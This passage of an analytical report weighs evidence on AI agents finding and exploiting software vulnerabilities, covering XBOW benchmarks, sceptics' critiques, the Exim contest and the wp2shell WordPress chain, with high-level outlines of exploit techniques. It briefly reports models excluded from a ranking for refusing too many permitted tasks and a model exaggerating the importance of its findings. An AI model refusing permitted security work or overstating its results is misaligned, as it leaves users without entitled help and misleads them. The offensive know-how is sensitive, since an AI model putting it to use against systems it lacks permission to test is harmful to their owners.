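The specialised systems led by 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points. The lead can shrink as models improve because a better model leaves fewer challenges to gain. Measured by failures, the harness's benefit was nearly the same in both comparisons, with MAPTA failing on 29% fewer challenges than Codex and PentestGPT V2 on 26% fewer. Upgrading the model helped much more, as Codex failed on about three-quarters fewer challenges with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5. GPT-5.5 had a limit of $5 per challenge, but this explains little of the difference, since it solved 89 challenges for $0.75 or less each.

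Between the two GPT-5 runs, 22 challenges went from solved to unsolved or the reverse, which implies that a single run's total varies by about three challenges through chance alone. PentestGPT V2's lead of about five challenges could therefore be luck. MAPTA's lead of ten is probably too large to be explained that way, if MAPTA's results vary about as much as Codex's.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers did not rerun either specialised system, and they had to repair about 40 of the challenges, so the test was not quite the same for every system. The models may have seen the public challenges or discussions of them in training, and giving the challenges new flags doesn't rule that out. All the models came from OpenAI, which may favour Codex. The study also did not include XBOW's commercial product, so the figures for MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 are at best a rough guide to what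 XBOW's harness adds.

Still, specialised design does not guarantee a better result. When Deng and colleagues ran five older penetration-testing systems with GPT-5 on the XBOW challenges, the best system solved 49% in the best of its three attempts. Codex, an ordinary agent, averaged 67.3% with the same model. Codex also beat OpenCode, another ordinary agent, by 14 points, a wider margin than the specialised agent MAPTA had over Codex.

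MAPTA did save money, costing about $21 for the whole set, while Codex needed two runs, at a total of about $55, to solve slightly more. Repeated runs are also less useful outside a benchmark. Researchers can see at once from the flag which attempts succeeded, but a real customer has no flags, so every extra run would produce more false positives unless a validator removed them. The flags thus replace validation, which is one of the main jobs of a commercial harness. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a harness can prevent damage or cover hundreds of applications.

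The challenges are also short. Deng and colleagues estimate that most take one to three steps, and they found that better tools fixed 68% of the failures. On GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps across several machines, 79% of failures persisted with better tools. PentestGPT V2 took over four of GOAD's five machines, while the older systems took over at most two. A specialised harness may therefore add more on long attacks than results on the XBOW challenges can show, though GOAD is a single small network.

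### XBOW's evaluation of Mythos Preview

XBOW's own tests also show large gains from better models. XBOW (2025) reported that switching to GPT-5 raised its agent's pass rate on an internal benchmark from 55% to 79%, and that the agent then broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time. In *GPT-5.5*, Ziegler (2026) reported that GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities in XBOW's benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. (GPT-5's 79% pass rate and 40% miss rate can't come from the same test, so XBOW must have changed the benchmark or the conditions.) GPT-5.5 therefore missed three-quarters fewer vulnerabilities than GPT-5, almost exactly the reduction Dhakal and colleagues found for the same two models in an ordinary agent.

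In spring 2026 Anthropic gave XBOW early access to Mythos Preview, a model then open only to selected organisations. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the tests, which involved ten XBOW experts. The main benchmark uses versions of open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities. An agent may take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, and passes only if it produces an exploit that XBOW can validate.

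Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. Ziegler had reported that Opus 4.6 missed 18%. If the 42% reduction is relative to that figure, Mythos Preview missed about 10%, the same as GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy. Mythos Preview also did well outside the benchmark, at reverse engineering and at finding flaws in compiled software.

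Mythos Preview was less impressive at judging findings than at producing them. It rejected false positives better than many earlier models, but it also rejected real vulnerabilities when the evidence didn't formally meet its criteria, and it tended to exaggerate the practical importance of what it found. XBOW also tested how well it judged whether a command was safe to run on a customer's site. On deliberately borderline examples it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. The small, cheap Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1%, though XBOW had tuned the prompts for it. Ziegler says that Mythos Preview often applied the rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their purpose. This is some evidence for having separate safety checks, since a model that is better at attacking may be worse at judging what is safe.

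XBOW then took away either the source code or the live site. Losing the live site hurt performance more, even though every vulnerability in the benchmark was visible in the code. Passing required a working exploit, and an agent without the live site couldn't test one. Mythos Preview did better without it than the other models did, which fits its strength at reading code. Reading an application's own code may also miss some real vulnerabilities that come from how a company has configured its software or combined its parts.

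Ziegler concludes that a model is "a brain without a body" and needs a system such as XBOW's to test live sites safely. Ford (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, makes the same case for GPT-5.5. XBOW sells that system, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. XBOW's evidence supports the narrower claim that an agent needs access to the live site to produce working exploits. Codex had that access in the Kroda Labs study without a specialised harness. Ziegler's colleagues also tried Mythos Preview in Claude Code, but the benchmark results compare models within XBOW's harness, so they can't show how much the harness contributed.

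The evaluation better supports choosing models by price. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model. After adjusting for estimated cost, Ziegler found that letting a cheaper model work for longer could produce better results for less money. This gives a harness that can switch between models an advantage that a customer tied to one model lacks.

Theori has used Mythos in its own sales argument. Xint's *You Don't Need Mythos* reports that Xint Code found every flagship vulnerability Anthropic had publicised, plus twelve new ones in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. The twelve new ones are stronger evidence because Theori already knew which projects contained the publicised flaws.

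### Newer models

XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* reports that in July 2026 Grok 4.5 eventually solved about 93% of XBOW's benchmark, slightly more than Mythos or GPT-5.5 solved in the same number of steps. On a budget of around $1, it solved about 75%, against 65% for the nearest alternatives. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead when cost mattered less. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performed like a leading closed model from several months earlier. Several models solve around 90% of the benchmark, which leaves little room to distinguish the best ones.

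Harder tests still show differences between AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware in which no flaws had been planted. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

Like XBOW's benchmark, BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated in November 2026, covers web applications and APIs, but its 100 challenges are private. Every model runs in the same neutral harness without source code, and a challenge counts as solved only if the agent proves all four stages of an attack. The top-ranked model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22 challenges and proved 178 of the 400 individual stages, so it often completed only part of an attack. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 at $1.59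 per success, compared with about $42 for Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol solved 5, fewer than the 12 its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved, perhaps because it stopped after an average of about six minutes per challenge rather than ten.

BB Arena sells similar challenges as training data, so it benefits from showing that they are difficult for models. It also excluded 11 configurations from the ranking because they refused too many tasks on safety grounds, and some of these configurations might have scored higher. Even so, 22% is far below the 92.3% that Codex reached with an older model on XBOW's public challenges. Prior exposure to those challenges may explain part of the gap, but the four-stage requirement probably explains much of it. Deng and colleagues found that planning matters most in attacks of that length.

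## Whether the results show exploit development or mostly web bugs

XBOW's HackerOne total and the benchmark scores all count working exploits, which vary greatly in difficulty. Demonstrating a familiar web bug is usually the easiest. An agent may need only one request to make a script run in a browser, and much the same request will work on other sites with the same flaw. Chaining is harder because the agent has to combine several weaknesses, some of them minor, into a serious compromise such as control of a server. To do this, it has to notice that exploiting one weakness makes it possible to exploit another.

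Exploiting a memory-corruption bug is usually harder still, because corrupting a program's memory tends to crash it. To run commands, the attacker has to arrange the memory so that the corruption changes something useful, and has to know where the relevant code and data are. Operating systems make those locations hard to predict with address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which moves parts of a program to unpredictable addresses when it starts. A reliable exploit therefore often needs a way to leak an address as well as the bug itself.

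*Picking apart PHP2Shell*, by the independent researcher AndrewMohawk (2026), describes the gap between triggering a bug and using it to run commands. It covers two memory bugs in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. AndrewMohawk could trigger both, but running commands also required memory addresses inside the target, which depended on the PHP build, the processor and the server's setup. Java4Shell, a memory flaw in Java, is a similar case. The research firm Calif said in November 2026 that attackers could use it to run code on six widely used applications, but other laboratories had by then reproduced only crashes and a memory leak, according to The Hacker News' *Software Security*.

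### The sceptics' case in 2025

Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US federal government, told CyberScoop that XBOW's findings were mostly "surface material". She based this on the badges on its HackerOne profile, which covered data leaks, XML flaws, XSS, command injection and access control. These are familiar types of bug, but even one that is easy to find can be very serious. Command injection, for example, lets an attacker run commands on a server.

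Ellis, the Bugcrowd founder, made the stronger argument that the bugs these agents find vary a lot in impact but are all "relatively easy to test for, and easy to programmatically confirm". A validator can confirm XSS in seconds, for example, so the agent soon learns whether an attempt succeeded and can try again. XBOW's campaign was therefore bound to favour such bugs, whether or not the agent was capable of more.

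Prins of HackerOne said that AI tools excel in volume but not yet in "business impact". He gave the example of a loophole in a workflow, which an AI can recognise only if it understands what the application is for. Some evidence also suggested that models struggled with long problems. CyberScoop cited a test by the security company DreadNode in which Claude solved 43 of 70 hacking challenges, but every model failed the two that take people longest.

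The harshest claim is that XSS accounted for 90% of XBOW's score. This is hearsay from the critic who counted XBOW's bounties, who was relaying a colleague's post on X. The colleague reportedly used the leaderboard's category feature, but outsiders can't check the figure against the reports because most are private. The figure also seems high given the severity grades XBOW published, since a third of the listed findings were high or critical and owners usually grade XSS as medium. XSS may well have been the largest category, as it was in the Docker Hub experiment.

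### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Ellis also said that discovery "isn't the hard part" of bug bounty work. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured discovery and exploitation separately. The researchers ran five open-source penetration-testing agents, all using Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 web applications with known vulnerabilities. Each agent first had to identify the vulnerability by its CVE number. If it failed, the researchers gave it the answer, and it then tried to exploit the flaw. The agents ran both with and without a library that included templates for known exploits.

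The headline result compares the best agent with the library, which exploited 90% of the flaws, to agents without the library, which found only about half. The table compares exploiting and finding flaws on equal terms, giving the average for the five agents followed by the range.

| Condition | Identified the flaw | Exploited the flaw, after help with identification if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the library | 54% (48–58%) | 57% (48–66%) |
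| With the library | 87% (84–90%) | 75% (62–90%) |

The agents were about equally good at identifying and exploiting flaws without the template library, but better at identifying them when they had it. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that agents are good at exploiting flaws but bad at finding them. It does show how much they depend on earlier human work. Even when they knew which published flaw to exploit, agents without templates failed 43% of the time. Adapting a template is also a much smaller achievement than developing an exploit from scratch.

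The test probably understates discovery, since an agent can notice a flaw without knowing its CVE number. In 51 cases without the library, an agent failed to identify a flaw but exploited it once given the answer. Yu and colleagues attribute many missed flaws to agents overlooking clues in long, messy scan results. The study did not include XBOW's product, and its targets had no active defences.

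### XBOW's harder examples

De Moor disagreed with the sceptics and told CyberScoop that XBOW would soon publish more complex findings. In March 2026, Ziegler described two attacks that he said XBOW's agents had carried out without human help.

The first was a chain of 48 steps that started with a low-severity SSRF flaw, which did not let the agent see the responses to its requests. The agent used the server's image processing to turn the contents of a private file into pixels, then rebuilt the file from them byte by byte. Ziegler names only about five stages, so the 48 steps are probably individual actions rather than separate weaknesses. It is still a real chain, and it turned a flaw that an owner might have ignored into one that exposes files on the server.

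In the second example, the agent attacked an application's encrypted cookie, a small piece of data that a browser stores for a website. The agent detected that the application's error messages differed depending on whether a decrypted cookie was correctly formatted. An attacker can use this difference, called a padding oracle, to recover the contents without the key. The agent wrote a program to do this and broke the cookie's encryption in 17.5 minutes. Dolan-Gavitt, who had taught the technique at New York University as the hardest attack in a two-week cryptography unit, said he was "shocked".

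The target was one of XBOW's benchmarks, though, so the flaw was there for the agent to find. The agent recognised a textbook attack and wrote the code for it, which is more than sending a standard web request, but the example doesn't show how often it finds such flaws in real products. Neither example involved memory corruption, and Ziegler gives no success rate for attacks of similar length.

### The dispute with the International AI Safety Report

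Ziegler used these examples to dispute the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. As Ziegler quotes it, the report concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from beginning to end. He argued that the report had assessed general-purpose AI and that specialised systems such as XBOW's were further along.

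He also conceded that the report was discussing complete intrusions, in which an attacker breaks in, moves from machine to machine, secures lasting access and steals data. XBOW's penetration tests have a limited scope and stop short of this. The concession removes most of the disagreement. The 48-step chain is evidence that AI can carry out a long attack, but the report claimed only that AI can't do so "reliably", and one success can't settle that.

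They also disagreed about how long a task AI can handle. The report estimated that agents could complete software tasks that take a human expert about 30 minutes. Ziegler called this the wrong measure and pointed out that XBOW had matched a human's 40-hour assessment in 28 minutes. But he also wrote that each of the small tasks XBOW gives its agents would take a person around 30 minutes. The result therefore shows that web penetration testing can be split into small tasks, not that an agent can handle a single 40-hour task. Memory-corruption exploits are harder to split because each step depends on exactly how the earlier ones left the program's memory.

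### The Exim bug

XBOW tried to build such an exploit in May 2026, after finding a memory-corruption bug in Exim, a widely used mail server. The maintainers' advisory, Exim (2026), rates the bug (CVE-2026-45185) 9.8 out of 10 for severity and credits Federico Kirschbaum of XBOW with reporting it. An attacker needs no account, but the bug affects only certain versions of Exim built with the GnuTLS encryption library. The advisory doesn't mention a working exploit.

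Kirschbaum and Luksenberg (2026) write in *Dead.Letter (CVE-2026-45185) How XBOW found an unauthenticated RCE on Exim* that XBOW found the bug during early tests of a product for finding flaws in compiled software, but they don't explain how much people contributed to the discovery. The bug lets an attacker write a single character into memory that Exim has already released. XBOW reported it before trying to build a full exploit. The maintainers planned to publish in seven days, so XBOW spent the week on a contest to build the exploit. Part of the team ran a language model in a harness, while an experienced exploit writer worked on the same bug with a language model as an assistant.

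The team did not simply give the model the bug and wait. They guided it through three versions of Exim, much as they might have trained a junior engineer:

- In the first version, ASLR was off and everything stayed at fixed addresses. The model had a working exploit soon after the first day. It used standard techniques that the exploit writer recognised from hacking competitions.
- In the second, ASLR was on, but Exim's own code and data stayed at fixed addresses. The model succeeded again after three or four days, this time by corrupting Exim's own system for managing memory. Earlier human exploits had attacked the same system, and the exploit writer thought the model had almost certainly drawn on them.
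- The third was the realistic version, in which Exim's own code and data moved too. The model got nowhere and did not leak even one address.

The exploit writer leaked an address from the realistic version but ran out of time to build a full exploit. The leak is best seen as joint work, although Kirschbaum and Luksenberg present the result as a win for the human. The exploit writer worked out how Exim's memory needed to be arranged, and the model then produced the arrangement within minutes. When allowed to choose its own approach, the model found a leak by a route the exploit writer had not considered. However, it had earlier installed the wrong version of Exim because the exploit writer had not specified one, and this made the memory problem harder to understand.

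XBOW's title claims slightly more than its evidence supports. The company found a critical bug in Exim and ran code on two weakened versions of it, but did not demonstrate remote code execution on a normal installation. Wiz's *CVE-2026-45185* lists no confirmed weaponised exploit by anyone else. The exploit writer concluded that language models alone were not "quite ready to write exploits against real-world software".

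That verdict was soon out of date. ExploitGym is a benchmark in which agents must turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits by themselves. In autumn 2026, The Hacker News reported scores of 48.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 54.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 32.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber. These scores are for AI models, not startups' products, but a product that uses such models could probably get further with Exim than XBOW's did in May.

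### The PHP flaws

The security company Depthfirst says it found phpAfterShell (CVE-2026-126714), a critical flaw in PHP that its maintainers fixed on 19 November 2026. Despite the similar name, it is a different kind of bug from PHP2Shell, the pair of memory flaws that AndrewMohawk studied. Calif's *php2shell* (2026) credits those flaws to Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz.

In phpAfterShell, an attacker interrupts PHP while it is saving a visitor's session, the data that a site keeps about a visit. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) describes the result as a deserialization flaw, meaning that PHP turns stored data that the attacker controls back into live objects. To run code, the attacker also needs a second weakness, such as suitable code in the application, so an exploit would chain weaknesses together rather than attack memory. Depthfirst's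 statement is evidence that it found the flaw, and the maintainers' severity score of 9.2 out of 10 is evidence that the flaw matters. Neither establishes that Depthfirst built a full exploit or how much of the work its staff did.

Another result from Depthfirst is better evidence of exploit development. In November 2026, its researcher Zheng Yu published exploits for memory-corruption bugs in PostgreSQL, MySQL and ClickHouse. The exploits let an account with few privileges run code on the database server. This is the hardest kind of exploit, but Yu is credited with the work, and it is unclear how much of it, if any, was done by AI.

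Calif is more open about combining the two. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes a project that pairs the newest AI models with human experts. The project found another memory bug in PHP and produced a working local exploit that gets around PHP's restrictions on dangerous functions. A local exploit is for an attacker who can already run code on the machine. Such an attacker can usually inspect memory more easily than one working from outside, which was the situation in the Exim contest.

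### The WordPress chain

The clearest case of AI developing a serious exploit involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra rather than a specialised startup product. In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber used the model to find wp2shell, a chain of two WordPress flaws that lets someone without an account run code on a standard installation with no plugins. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls it the first critical flaw of this kind in WordPress's core software in nearly a decade.

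Kues gave the model a clean copy of the source code and a prompt adapted from one for solving hard mathematical problems. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, he asked for a complete exploit chain that started with no access and ended in remote code execution, allowed up to four agents, and told them to work for at least six hours. He told the model not to read WordPress's change logs or compare versions online, to keep it from just looking for recently fixed bugs. CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks* reports that the model found both the initial SQL injection and the complicated route from there to running code.

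The search took about ten hours and cost roughly $25 in computing, according to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026). That excludes the time Kues spent choosing the target, steering the model, checking its output and handling the disclosure. He expects that researchers will increasingly do this kind of work while models do most of the technical exploit development.

Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) reports that two other companies, Calif and Hacktron, confirmed the exploit chain worked by reproducing all of it before other exploits appeared on GitHub. Criminals were attacking WordPress sites on a large scale within two days of the fix.

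Calif then used wp2shell as the starting point for a longer attack. On a well-defended server, an attacker who can run PHP may still be unable to run system commands or write files. Calif's *The WordPress Chain Massacre* says the researchers used Codex to build a chain in under an hour that would usually take a skilled operator a few weeks.

### Which criticisms still hold

Koran's description was reasonable for much of what XBOW reported in 2025, but wp2shell shows that AI can now do more than he described. The chain began with SQL injection in software that people had been examining for years. SQL injection is one of the most familiar web bugs, but such bugs can still be very hard to find and exploit. The evidence is weaker for autonomous products than for AI models, because Kues directed the wp2shell search himself and XBOW's best public chain only read files.

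Ellis was right that agents do well on flaws that are easy to confirm, but ease of confirmation was a poor guide to difficulty. wp2shell was easy to confirm too, because a server either runs the attacker's command or doesn't. Ellis's argument still applies to flaws without such a clear test.

Prins's claim about impact is out of date if by "impact" he meant severity, since few web flaws could affect more people than one in WordPress. His point about workflows has held up better, because judging workflow flaws still depends on inferring what an application's owner intended.

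The sceptics' doubts about XBOW remain justified for memory corruption. Its product helped find a critical bug, but its most detailed public test did not produce an exploit for the version of Exim that people actually use.
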